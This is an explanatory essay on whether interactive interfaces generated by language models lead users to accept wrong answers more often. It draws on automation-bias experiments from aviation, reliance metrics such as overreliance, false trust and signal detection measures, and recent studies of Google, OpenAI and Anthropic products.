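# Do interfaces generated by language models make people rely too much on what the models say?

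## What generated interfaces are and how overreliance is measured

A generated interface is a page, chart, form or interactive tool that a language model builds for one request. The software industry calls the technique generative UI. Chatbots used to answer in plain or formatted text, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI now let theirs answer some questions with a small piece of working software. The worry that this could cause overreliance comes from older research on automation bias, the tendency to use a machine's cue in place of one's own search for information. It leads to commission errors, when people follow a machine's wrong advice, and omission errors, when people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. If the look and layout of advice affect how often people make these errors, generated interfaces may change how often users believe a chatbot when it is wrong.

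A user might ask what a $300,000 mortgage at 6% interest would cost over 15 years and over 30. A text answer could explain in two sentences that the 15-year loan costs about $2,532 a month, with $156,000 of total interest, and the 30-year loan about $1,799 a month, with $348,000 of interest. It might also include the formula. A generated interface shows the same figures in large type above a chart, with sliders for the loan, rate and term that update the results as the user drags them. Google has demonstrated a similar mortgage calculator inside its search engine, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands Generative UI Beyond AI Mode Into AI Overviews* (2026).

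Both answers can contain the same mistake. Suppose the user wants to know her whole monthly housing cost and the model leaves out property tax and insurance. The text then understates the cost twice, and the calculator understates it at every slider setting. But the calculator lets her enter a loan whose real payment she already knows and compare the two figures, which she can't do with the text. Much of the dispute is about whether people run such checks when they can.

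### How Google's system builds a page

*Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Google system turns a typed request into a web page. An ordinary language model generates the page. It follows a long set of instructions and uses a server that gives it access to tools such as web search and image generation. Small programs then repair the result.

The paper reprints an example of the instructions given to the model. The example is about 3,000 words long and comes from an early prototype, so the wording in Google's products may differ. The model must build an interactive application even where a line of text would do, so someone who asks for the time should get a working clock. It must not use long stretches of text or dummy data. Before writing any code, it has to interpret the request, plan the application, list the facts and pictures it needs, search for them,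 think up about a dozen features and discard the weak ones.

The prototype's instructions require the model to search whenever a request concerns a particular person, place, organisation or event, and to support every factual claim on the page with search results. But the model is not instructed to show users which result supports which claim, so users cannot see any checking it does.

They are just as strict about appearance: "Aim for a polished, professional look and feel." The polish that matters for reliance is visual finish, such as layout, typography, colour and icons, that carries no information about accuracy. Since the same instruction applies to every request, a page based on one doubtful search result should look about as polished as a page based on ten good ones.

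The model then writes a complete web page, using HTML for the content, CSS for the styling and JavaScript for the behaviour. The user's browser displays the page unchanged. Tool results can go back to the model, which can use them to improve the page, or straight to the browser, which is faster. In the prototype, pictures go straight to the browser. The model writes a search phrase or a description into the page, and the browser loads whatever the server returns. The model may therefore caption a photograph it has never processed, which can cause a kind of error that can't occur in a plain text answer.

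Leviathan and colleagues list nine jobs that the repair programs do before the page reaches the user. The programs insert the access keys that services such as Google Maps require, fix several kinds of broken JavaScript and CSS, correct badly formatted text, remove citations the model wrongly placed inside the program code, and deal with icons the model invented. All of these jobs concern whether the page runs and displays properly, and none involves comparing a number on the page with its source.

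That division of labour matters more as models improve. On prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, Leviathan and colleagues found output errors in 60% of the results from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, an older and smaller Google model, and in 29% of those from Gemini 2.0 Flash. They found none with the three newer models they tested. The errors they describe are faults in the code. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2025), which announced the system, still warned of "occasional inaccuracies" in the outputs. Engineers have found it easier to remove faults like broken buttons, which give users a reason to doubt the page, than errors like a wrong date in a well-designed timeline, which give them none.

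Raters in Google's own tests strongly preferred generated interfaces to ordinary formatted text. Their preference doesn't show how much they relied on what the interfaces said, or whether they would have noticed a mistake.

### Free generation and ready-made components

A model need not write a whole page. It can also pick a component that human developers have already built, say a calculator or a comparison table, and fill in the values. Leviathan and colleagues call this older approach "Templated UI" and present their own system as a break from it. Google Cloud's *What is Generative UI?*, a guide for software developers, places the methods on a scale from control to flexibility:

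| Method | What the model produces | What the developers gain and give up |
|---|---|---|
| Static | A choice from a fixed library of hand-built components | Most control and consistency, little visual freedom |
| Declarative | A structured description of cards, lists and other elements, which another program draws | A balance of consistency and expressive range |
| Open-ended | Raw page code | Most freedom, with larger security and styling risks |

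With static and declarative methods, much of the responsibility falls on the host application, the developer-written program, such as a chat app, that displays what the model generates. In the mortgage example, a developer would have written and tested the payment formula once, and the model would supply only the loan, the rate and the term. With open-ended generation, the model writes the formula afresh each time, and any error in it affects everything the user sees. A catalogue of tested components can therefore protect against only some errors, because a correct calculator still gives the wrong payment if the interest rate entered is wrong.

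Commercial products mix the methods. At its 2026 developer conference, Google said its search engine both designs custom layouts and assembles components such as tables, graphs and simulations (*100 things we announced at I/O 2026*, 2026). OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT draws on a library of components (Wheatley, *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive*, 2026). In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, the user changes the number of guests in a plan for a lamb roast, and the recipe recalculates the ingredients.

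A tool assembled from a library may still not work. Pathak (2026), in *I made 4 apps with ChatGPT's Intelligent UI*, got a clean and usable bill splitter within seconds. He also got a coffee-brewing guide with presets, adjustable variables and a tasting journal, which impressed him until he found that its timer did not run, even after ChatGPT rebuilt the whole guide. A third tool, for following Formula 1, looked sleek but, according to its small print, would not update itself. The broken timer is annoying, but nobody will rely on it for long. The Formula 1 tool is closer to the problem of overreliance, because a week later its racing schedule may be out of date but will look the same.

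### Where people meet generated interfaces

Anthropic's chatbot Claude can create "artifacts", which open beside the conversation and can be edited, kept and shared. According to Anthropic's *What are artifacts and how do I use them?*, they include documents, diagrams, dashboards and small interactive tools, and are available on every plan, including the free one. Claude creates an artifact when the content is substantial (typically over 15 lines), makes sense outside the conversation, and is something the user will probably want to change or return to. An interactive budget planner counts as a generated interface in the sense used here, but a plain report does not.

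In March 2026 Anthropic added a lighter form, in which Claude can place charts and diagrams within its replies that change or disappear as the conversation moves on. Anthropic's *Claude adesso può creare tabelle interattive, diagrammi e visualizzazioni* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks how compound interest works and gets an interactive curve. The feature is on by default. For some topics, such as recipes, Claude instead uses formats that Anthropic designed in advance.

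Google released its system on 18 November 2025 in the Gemini app and in AI Mode, the chatbot-like part of Google Search. At first, only paying subscribers in the United States could use it in AI Mode. By 19 August 2026, the feature had launched worldwide in English in AI Mode and had begun to reach AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear among ordinary search results (Verma, 2026, *5 new ways to level up your learning with Search*). A search for "ph scale" can now bring up an interactive diagram, and a follow-up question can plot citrus fruits on it. Search Engine Journal noted that Google had not said which kinds of query would trigger the feature.

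OpenAI followed on 7 October 2026 with Intelligent UI, introduced alongside its GPT-6 models in ChatGPT. The *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) mention side-by-side comparisons, diagrams, calculators, bill splitters and games. Paying users got it that day, and the rollout to free users began the next day. Intelligent UI works with every reasoning setting from the quickest up to "Extra High", but not with the Pro setting above them, which runs a different model. A richer display in ChatGPT therefore doesn't indicate a more careful answer. A free user may get an interactive page from a smaller model, while a subscriber who has chosen the most thorough setting gets text.

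In all these products, the software can choose the format without being asked, which makes everyday usage data hard to interpret. If people accept more answers from calculators than from paragraphs, the reason may be that chatbots use calculators for easier questions. A fair comparison has to present the same content, with the same mistakes, in both formats.

### Trust, reliance and the ways to count them

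Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system's outputs are sound, while reliance is the behaviour of accepting those outputs or acting on them. They often go together, but someone in a hurry may copy a figure she half doubts, and someone who trusts a chatbot may still check the dose of a medicine elsewhere. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by recording which outputs people accept or reject.

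Researchers first mark each answer as right or wrong, then count how many right answers people accept and reject, and how many wrong answers they accept and reject. The main measures of reliance can be calculated from these four counts.

- Overreliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers
- Underreliance = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers
- Accuracy of judgement = (right answers accepted + wrong answers rejected) ÷ all answers
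- False trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

The term "false trust" comes from *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). Despite its name, it measures people's judgements, not their attitudes. It is easy to confuse with overreliance because both measures count the wrong answers that people accept. Overreliance is the share of wrong answers that people accept, whereas false trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. A better model lowers false trust even if its users are no more careful, because it gives fewer wrong answers.

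The experiment by Palod and colleagues shows how far the two can diverge. They gave high-school graduates hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with a language model's answer, and paid them a bonus each time they correctly judged whether the answer was right. Everyone saw eight problems, four with right answers and four with wrong ones. The researchers chose an even split because when a model is nearly always right, people who accept every answer seldom go wrong, so every way of presenting the answers looks fine. Some participants saw only the answer, while others also saw an explanation supporting it.

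The explanation lowered false trust from 47.3% to 43.9%, but the precision and recall that Palod and colleagues report imply that overreliance rose from about 53% to about 58%. Participants who read the explanation accepted more wrong answers, but they also accepted many more right ones (75% of them, against 61%), so wrong answers made up a smaller share of the answers they accepted. A reader who saw only the false trust figures would conclude that the explanation had made people better at spotting errors.

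Overall accuracy can also hide differences in overreliance, because the same score can come from quite different patterns of error. In the same experiment, people who saw the model's full reasoning and people who saw arguments for and against the answer were equally accurate, at 60.4%. But those who saw the full reasoning accepted about 55% of the wrong answers, compared with about 47% for those who saw both sides. Each group had only 25 people, so the differences may be partly chance.

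Calibration brings trust back in. It describes how closely a person's trust follows the system's actual accuracy, case by case. To measure it, researchers can ask people how likely each answer is to be right, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compare the reply with the outcome:

Calibration error = the average of (stated trust − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a user's confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. A user who puts every answer at 0.8 matches the model's average accuracy exactly and scores 0.16. A user who puts the right answers at 0.9 and the wrong ones at 0.4 scores only 0.04. Statisticians often reserve the word "calibration" for the match between stated confidence and average accuracy. For overreliance, the case-by-case measure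 is the useful one, because knowing how good a chatbot is in general doesn't help a user spot which answers are wrong.

### Two hundred answers in two formats

An invented example illustrates the measures together. A model gives 200 answers, 160 right and 40 wrong. One group reads them as text, and another gets the same answers as generated interfaces.

| | Text: accept | Text: reject | Interface: accept | Interface: reject |
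|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 right answers | 136 | 24 | 152 | 8 |
| 40 wrong answers | 16 | 24 | 24 | 16 |

Overreliance rises from 40% with text (16 of 40) to 60% with the interface (24 of 40), and false trust rises from 10.5% to 13.6%. But underreliance falls from 15% to 5%, and the number of correct judgements rises from 160 to 168. A company could therefore truthfully report that its interface helps people judge answers better, even though it also makes them 50% more likely to accept a mistake.

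Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, explains how both can be true. It assumes that each answer gives the reader an impression of soundness, and that the reader accepts the answer if that impression is stronger than some threshold. Right answers give stronger impressions on average, but some wrong answers seem sounder than some right ones. Two quantities describe a reader's performance. The first, d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the reader can tell right answers from wrong ones, and is the distance between the average impressions the two kinds give. The second, c, is the position of the threshold. Zero is neutral, and a negative value means that the reader leans towards accepting.

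In the standard version of the theory, both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width. Let H be the share of right answers that people accept and F the share of wrong answers that they accept, which is overreliance. The function z turns a proportion into the matching position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.85) is about 1.04. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

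For text, H is 0.85 and F is 0.40, which gives d′ = 1.04 + 0.25 = 1.29 and c = −0.39. For the interface, H is 0.95 and F is 0.60, which gives d′ = 1.64 − 0.25 = 1.39 and c = −0.95. The interface mostly made people more willing to say yes, and barely changed their ability to tell right from wrong. If every judgement is independent, the change in c is about three times its standard error, while the difference of 0.10 in d′ is less than a third of its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

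Readers of the text accept 76% of the answers, users of the interface accept 88%, and the model is right 80% of the time. A questionnaire on trust could not show whether the interface group's higher acceptance is good or bad. That group would probably report more trust, and some extra trust would be justified, since the text group rejects 24 correct answers.

Overall accuracy is not a much better way to compare the formats. Someone who accepted all 200 answers without reading them would make 160 correct judgements, as many as the careful readers of the text. When a model is usually right, a lower threshold for accepting its answers tends to produce more correct judgements. For a person with the interface group's d′, the threshold that maximises correct judgements is about −1.00, close to the group's actual threshold of −0.95. With a weaker model, the interface group would lose its advantage.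 If only half the answers were right and people accepted right and wrong ones at the same rates as before, the text group would judge 72.5% correctly and the interface group 67.5%. The two groups would be equally accurate if two-thirds of the answers were right.

A count of correct judgements also gives every mistake the same weight. In the example, people using the interface reject 16 fewer right answers but accept 8 more wrong ones. That may be a good trade if rejecting a right answer means spending a minute checking a restaurant bill and accepting a wrong one means overpaying by a dollar, but it almost certainly isn't for the dose of a medicine. With these numbers, the interface leaves people worse off whenever accepting a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one.

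## The case that generated interfaces will increase overreliance

Those who expect generated interfaces to increase overreliance argue from research on cockpits and control rooms. People who work with a usually reliable machine often follow its wrong advice, even when an instrument with the correct reading is in plain view. How often they do this depends partly on how the machine displays the advice. A generated interface can recommend an action as well as report facts. It also combines scattered information into a single display and hides the steps behind the result in program code. On this view, these features either give users less reason to check an answer or make checking harder.

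Experiments strongly support the claim about people and partly support the claim about displays. Extending these findings to chatbots is an inference, since the main experiments date from around 2000.

### A simulated flight with an imperfect aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the design. Eighty students each flew eight flights of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. In one quarter of the screen, they used a joystick to keep their aircraft's symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge went into its red zone.

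Half of the students had an automated aid, which used the remaining quarter of the screen to announce events and recommend responses. The researchers programmed it to fail on 12 of 100 events. On six it displayed nothing, and on the other six it gave a directive that the map or gauges contradicted. The students knew that the aid could fail in both ways and that the other instruments were always right, so they could check a directive with a glance at another part of the screen.

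| What the aid did | Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right directive | 88 | 83.0 correct responses | 71.9 correct responses |
| Displayed nothing | 6 | 3.6 noticed | 5.8 noticed |
| Gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.1 not followed | No directive to follow |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce (omission errors), while those without it missed 3% of the same events. Commission errors were even more frequent, with students following 65% of the aid's wrong directives. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

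Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.7 without it. They responded correctly to about 11 more events where the aid was right, but about six fewer where it was wrong or silent. Overreliance on directives was 65%, but false trust was only about 4.5% because few of the directives were wrong.

In a rough signal detection analysis that counts every correct response as an accepted directive, the students accepted about 94% of right directives (H) and 65% of wrong ones (F), so d′ is about 1.2 and c about −1.0. They leaned heavily towards accepting directives and were rather bad at telling right ones from wrong ones. The map and gauges would have let them do this easily and perfectly, but they made little use of them.

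The students in the experiment obeyed an aid that was a plain box of messages. That is strong evidence of automation bias, but it doesn't show that a richer display makes the bias worse. It therefore doesn't support the warning about automation's "seductively comforting displays" that Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gave when it covered the experiment. To test whether the display matters, researchers have to give people the same kind of advice in different forms.

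### Displays that report and displays that instruct

Ice can make either the wing or the tailplane of an aircraft stall, and the two stalls call for nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who misjudges where the ice is can make things worse. In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine. One group had no aid, one had a status display that showed where the ice was, and one had a command display that recommended what to do about it.

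*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, including Sarter, 2002) describes the set-up. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a simulator that moved and shook as an iced aircraft would. Eight approaches had ice on the wing, eight on the tailplane, and four had none. The aid's information was right 70% of the time.

Both displays helped pilots when they were right and hurt their performance when they were wrong. Pilots stalled on 30% of approaches without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. Bragg and colleagues do not report these rates separately for each display, but Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information hurt performance more when it came as a command, and also when the icing condition was unfamiliar. They concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly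 reliable.

If those stall rates held on every approach, an aid that was right 70% of the time would have led to stalls on about 39% of them, compared with 30% without any aid. It would have had to be right about 83% of the time to do as well as no aid. In the students' task, an aid that erred less often and led to milder mistakes was still worth having. Whether overreliance outweighs the benefits of a machine's advice depends on how often the advice is wrong and how serious the resulting mistakes are, so a chatbot that is excellent at recipes may do more harm than good on drug interactions.

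A mistaken command can do more damage than a mistaken report because it is harder to check. A pilot who reads that there is ice on the tail still has to work out what to do, and may notice while doing so that the aircraft isn't behaving as it should with ice there. Bragg and colleagues point out that a command display saves the crew the step from diagnosis to action. To check the command, the pilot has to reason backwards from the recommended action to the condition that would justify it, and then look for signs of that condition. They add that a command may still be preferable when the pilot must act at once, even at the risk of sometimes acting wrongly. People seldom face that kind of time pressure when they consult a chatbot.

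A generated page that compares three loans could show their costs in a table, like a status display, or put one of them on a large card marked "Best for you", like a command display. But text can recommend a loan too. The icing experiment varied what the machine communicated and did not compare words with graphics, so it supports the worry about generated interfaces only to the extent that they recommend more often than text does, more prominently, or with fewer reasons.

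A later icing experiment changed a different part of the display. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots fly 28 approaches each. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw a continually updated indication of the system's confidence. Pilots with the updated information had significantly fewer stalls, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working. The result helps the pessimist's case by showing that a display can change how people use bad advice, but it also complicates that case because the change was for the better.

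*Automation Bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012), a systematic review concerned mainly with health care, lists the position of advice on the screen, updated confidence levels, and whether the system gives information or recommendations as design factors that can reduce the bias. The last two match the icing findings, so the review adds little independent support for them. The position of advice is the factor closest to layout. A page generator that puts its main figure in large type at the top makes that figure prominent every time it runs, whether or not the prominence is justified.

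### Realism and integration

How real the display looks might also matter. Yeh and Wickens (2001), in *Display Signaling in Augmented Reality*, had 16 military personnel pilot an unmanned aircraft and search for targets camouflaged in the terrain. Cues on the display drew attention to some of the targets. The researchers showed the terrain at two levels of realism and made the cues correct either 100% or 75% of the time.

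Cues helped people find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones, an effect called attentional tunnelling. This resembles an omission error, in which people overlook what the machine has not pointed out. Both the benefit and the tunnelling were smaller when the cues were less reliable. With more realistic terrain, people relied more on the cues, but only when the cues were reliable, and relying more on correct cues is not overreliance.

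Other accounts of this research further weaken the evidence for a link between realism and trust. Yeh and Wickens (2000), in *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, describe a very similar experiment, also with 16 military personnel, in which half steered through the terrain and half watched. Neither realism nor interactivity directly influenced trust in the display. Yeh's doctoral dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), attributes the effects of realism to targets being harder to see in the more detailed scene. It attributes the effects of interactivity to the extra demands on people, which affected how they performed when cues were unreliable.

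So realism seems to have made people more dependent on the cue by making the world harder to inspect. A crowded dashboard might also increase dependence on advice when a user is looking for one suspicious number. A clean page with plenty of white space might reduce it, however polished the page looked. The experiments also made the terrain behind the advice realistic, whereas a generated interface makes the advice itself look polished.

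Pessimists expect people to be less critical when one display combines a machine's advice with the information it concerns, because the display hides which parts are fact and which are inference. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how trust affects people's use of machines, cites an experiment by Meyer that found the opposite. People became more cautious when Meyer integrated warnings with the signal they were monitoring. Perhaps seeing the warning and the evidence side by side helped. A generated chart might have the same benefit if it showed the underlying data next to the model's conclusion, but not if it showed only a summary score.

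### How appearance could feed trust

The argument most needs evidence that visual finish alone can make people more accepting, and the experiments don't provide it. Lee and See's model offers a theoretical reason to think it can. The display of information is one of the model's three critical elements, along with context and the feedback between trust and reliance. They hold that people form trust by reasoning about evidence, by analogy with what they know of similar people, things or situations, and through feeling.

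Polish could increase trust through resemblance and feeling, even though it should have no effect on a purely analytic judge. A generated mortgage calculator looks like the one on a bank's website, and a user may extend to it the trust that the bank's calculator has earned, even if the model wrote its formula a few seconds ago. Applying the theory to generated pages is an extrapolation, but users wouldn't have to be foolish to respond this way. For most of the history of software, a tool that looked finished had usually taken a good deal of time and money to build, so its appearance was a fair clue to how much care had gone into it.

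The theory also explains how a small effect could grow. People who trust a system monitor it less, so they miss some of its faults, and their trust goes on rising. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation can describe how trust changes, and that such an analysis explained between 60% and 86% of the variation in operators' reliance in one set of data. In its simplest form the equation is:

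dT/dt = (P − T) ÷ τ

T is the person's trust, P is the performance the person has observed, and τ sets how slowly trust catches up. If P stays constant, trust ends up equal to it. The trouble is that P includes only the errors the person notices. If a model is wrong in a share e of its answers and the user notices a share n of those errors, then:

P = 1 − (e × n)

Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time. A user who notices half of its errors will come to trust it as if it were right 90% of the time, and one who notices a quarter will trust it as if it were right 95% of the time. Its actual accuracy is 80% in both cases. If higher trust then leads to less checking, the user will notice even fewer errors. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a display could produce overtrust just by making errors less noticeable, even if it isn't persuasive.

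According to Lee and See, trust in a system tends to reflect its worst behaviour, and a small fault with unpredictable results can damage trust more than a large but constant one. Google's repair programs, which fix broken code but not wrong facts, may therefore raise users' trust in a page without making its facts more accurate.

Trust cannot be the whole explanation, however, because people can have a modest opinion of a machine and still leave the monitoring to it. The students in the flight experiment put their aid's reliability at about 82%, when it was really 94%, and still followed most of its wrong directives. Skitka found that students who felt the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

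### Attention, expertise and instruction

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) explains both problems mainly by where people direct their attention. People with several things to do turn their attention away from whatever the machine seems to be handling. If the machine then misses a problem, they miss it too because they aren't looking for it (an omission error). If it gives wrong advice, they may follow it without checking the evidence against it, or look at that evidence without taking it in (a commission error).

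Research that Lee and See review fits this account. When monitoring a machine was people's only task, they detected almost all of its failures. When they had other tasks as well and the machine was highly reliable, they missed many more. The result held when researchers repeated the work with experienced pilots and with rare faults, to check whether inexperienced participants or unrealistically frequent faults explained it. Chatbot users also have a task besides checking the machine, such as planning a trip or finishing a report, and they use the generated page to get it done.

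Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts and beginners, individuals and teams, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. A second experiment in Skitka's report illustrates this. In it, 144 students did the same flight task, alone or in pairs. Some learned only that they could check the aid's directives against the instruments, others learned that they must, and a third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the participants, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive.

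Neither the "Verify" prompt nor a second crew member had any effect. Students who learned that they could check followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong directives, and those who learned that they must check followed 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance. Training about the errors lowered the average to 2.59. That is a real improvement, but students still followed 43% of the wrong directives, and none of the measures reduced omission errors.

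Of the features tested in these experiments, the "Verify" prompt is the most similar to the small print warning that a chatbot can make mistakes. A warning on every message doesn't show which message is wrong. That may be why the prompt failed while the changing confidence display in the second icing experiment succeeded, although the two experiments differed in many other ways.

Knowing the subject may protect people from overreliance better than general experience with the machine does. Wrong advice hurt the pilots in the icing study most in unfamiliar conditions. Lee and See also describe a study of a car navigation aid in which errors reduced trust and reliance less among drivers in an unfamiliar city, who were less confident in their own knowledge. People often turn to chatbots because they don't know the subject. That makes overreliance more likely in any format, and it means that users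 of a generated interface have little besides the page itself to help them judge what it says.

Not all neglect of checking is a mistake. Lee and See mention Moray's suggestion that people who monitor a machine imperfectly may be balancing the cost of monitoring against the probability of failure. For a chatbot answer, checking is worthwhile when:

p × s × L > c

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, s is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss that catching it would avoid, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose a user thinks a monthly payment has a 5% chance of being wrong, a check would catch 80% of such errors, and a mistake would cost her $500. Then a check is worth up to $20 of her time. If she lowers her estimate of p to 2% because the calculator looks polished, the check seems worth only $8. If she would have to read JavaScript to find the formula, c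 may be far higher than either amount.

The inequality shows two ways a generated interface could do harm. It could make the user too confident, so that she underestimates p and skips a check she ought to make. It could also hide the working, which raises c until the check really isn't worth her while. More caution from users would solve only the first problem, and the second calls for a page that is easier to inspect.

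### Four predictions

This research leads to four predictions about generated interfaces. Each assumes that the versions being compared contain the same information and mistakes.

1. Users will accept more wrong content from a generated interface than from text. This is an extrapolation. Skitka and colleagues showed that people follow wrong advice, but they did so with plain messages, so their finding applies to text at least as well as to anything richer. Lee and See's theory supplies a mechanism, through resemblance, feeling and unnoticed errors, but no measurement for generated pages. Anthropic's AI Fluency Index, a study of how people use Claude, bears on whether users question what it builds for them. The prediction would fail if overreliance were the same in both formats, or if the interface persuaded people to accept only more of the right answers.

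2. The effect will be larger when the layout recommends something than when it shows data. Sarter and Schroeder support this directly, since wrong commands cost their pilots more than wrong status information. It is the best supported of the four, although it rests mainly on one experiment with nine pilots in each group, and whether results from cockpits hold for chatbot users is a question in itself. The extrapolation lies in treating a highlighted card or a "best choice" badge as a command. A badge is easier to ignore than an instruction during an emergency, and a user who has time to read the table beneath it may do so.

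3. The effect will grow with the realism and integration of the display. This has the weakest support. Yeh and Wickens found in 2001 that realism increased reliance on cues, but only when the cues were reliable, and their paper of the previous year reports no direct influence of realism on trust. Meyer's result on integrated warnings points the other way. The prediction would be more plausible if it covered only integration that removes the evidence from view, such as a single score calculated from a dozen sources. In that form it is largely a special case of the prediction about checking cost.

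4. The effect will grow with checking cost. The support here is indirect but comes from several directions. Yeh traced the effects of realism to targets that were harder to see. People in the monitoring studies missed more failures when other tasks competed for their attention, which makes every check more expensive. Moray's account of monitoring implies the same relation. None of these researchers changed the cost of a check while holding everything else constant, so the size of the effect is unknown. The flight experiment also suggests a limit to what cheap checks can achieve, since students followed 65% of the wrong directives when a check took one glance. Still, if the prediction is right it applies in both directions: a generated interface that made errors easier to find than they are in text should reduce overreliance.

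## The case that generated interfaces need not increase overreliance

A generated interface can make mistakes easier to find as well as harder. Optimists argue that a structured page shows people what they are agreeing to, and that people who use chatbots already know not to believe everything they read. Others reject the question, arguing that generated interfaces vary too much in design to have a single effect. None of the studies behind these arguments measured how often people accept wrong content from a generated interface, so they support the case only indirectly.

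### Seeing what you agree to

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to book a flight. In text, the chatbot asks about the date, airline and luggage over several messages, so when it offers to book, the user has to remember or scroll back to know what she is agreeing to. The chatbot may also have assumed an economy seat without mentioning it. A form with a cabin field would show that assumption beside the other details before she submits.

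*When Interfaces Speak* (October 2026), a study from the University of Hong Kong and Microsoft Research, describes a system that uses two models. The first searches a database with tools that can read records but not change them. The second works out which details can be settled from the records and which only the user can decide, then writes a page with a suitable control for each choice left to the user. After the user submits the page, the first model checks the choices and makes the booking.

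To compare this with text, the researchers had six reviewers work through 100 routine tasks, such as making bookings and changing reservations. For each task, three randomly chosen reviewers used the generated interface and the other three used text, which gave 300 interactions in each format. A language model converted the interface into text, so both versions contained the same options and details. Reviewers needed an average of 3.4 rounds of dialogue with text and 1.2 with the interface.

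A round is one message or one submitted form, plus the reply. A form counts as one round however many fields the user changes, so any form would save some rounds. But an average of 1.2 rounds means that at least three-quarters of the interface interactions reached the right result on the first submission. So for these tasks, people could usually see the choices and express what they wanted.

We don't know whether the reviewers would have caught a mistake. An interaction ended only when the system had produced the correct booking, so no reviewer could finish with a wrong one. The researchers planted no errors and did not count how many wrong details people approved. They also used only tasks for which four models had each produced a working page in all three attempts. This kept broken pages from distorting the comparison, but people who use such a system will also encounter pages that don't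 work.

The same study shows how those pages can fail. In a separate analysis of 1,200 sessions with simulated users, 800 sessions failed. In 356 of those, the system took the right kind of action but got a detail or the final result wrong, although some mismatches were as trivial as the order of a list. One page locked the cabin class at "Economy" when the task called for "Premium Economy", and a user who noticed the error could not have corrected it on the page. The system fills in the settled details so that the user can concentrate on the open ones, which draws her attention away from any error in the settled ones. Parasuraman and Manzey's work on attention suggests that she would often miss such an error.

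A form also shows users only the assumptions that have a field. A booking form will probably include cabin class, because the airline's database requires it. But a model can leave property tax out of a mortgage calculator, and a user who checks every field won't find it. The argument from structure is therefore stronger for transactions, where a database fixes the list of details, than for advice, where the model generates the list.

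### Do wary users behave warily?

Surveys support the claim that people have doubts. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. About 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 11% found its results very trustworthy. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they checked its output at least sometimes. But these are self-reports, and someone who checks one answer in fifty could truthfully say "sometimes".

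Records of real conversations show less checking. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify about 369,000 user replies to chatbot answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these replies and carried on in the rest. The true rate of checking may be higher, since the records don't show whether anyone opened a search engine. The records are still compatible with the survey, because most people can check sometimes even if most answers go unquestioned in the chat.

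Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks*, looked at wariness more closely. They asked 20 people, 18 of them from computer science, to make decisions about a simulated factory. Each person did two tasks with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and two with a commercial dashboard of charts and tables. One of the researchers holds a senior post at the company that makes the dashboard. Afterwards, participants compared the two:

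| Question | Chatbot | Dashboard | Both or equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is more useful? | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Which gives you more confidence? | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Which would you choose when speed matters? | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Which would you choose when confidence matters? | 0 | 18 | 2 |

Optimists can point out that these participants didn't mistake convenience for reliability. But every figure in the table is self-reported, and participants also said they often used the chatbot's answers to finish a task while still doubting them. Figliè and colleagues did not count how many wrong answers participants accepted this way.

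The result is also a problem for the view that generated interfaces need not increase overreliance, because the interface that people trusted was the graphical one. Participants said the dashboard gave them confidence because they could see the underlying values. A generated page can look just like a dashboard while displaying numbers that a model has made up. If people trust such a page as much, the 18 votes for the dashboard suggest that generated interfaces could increase overreliance.

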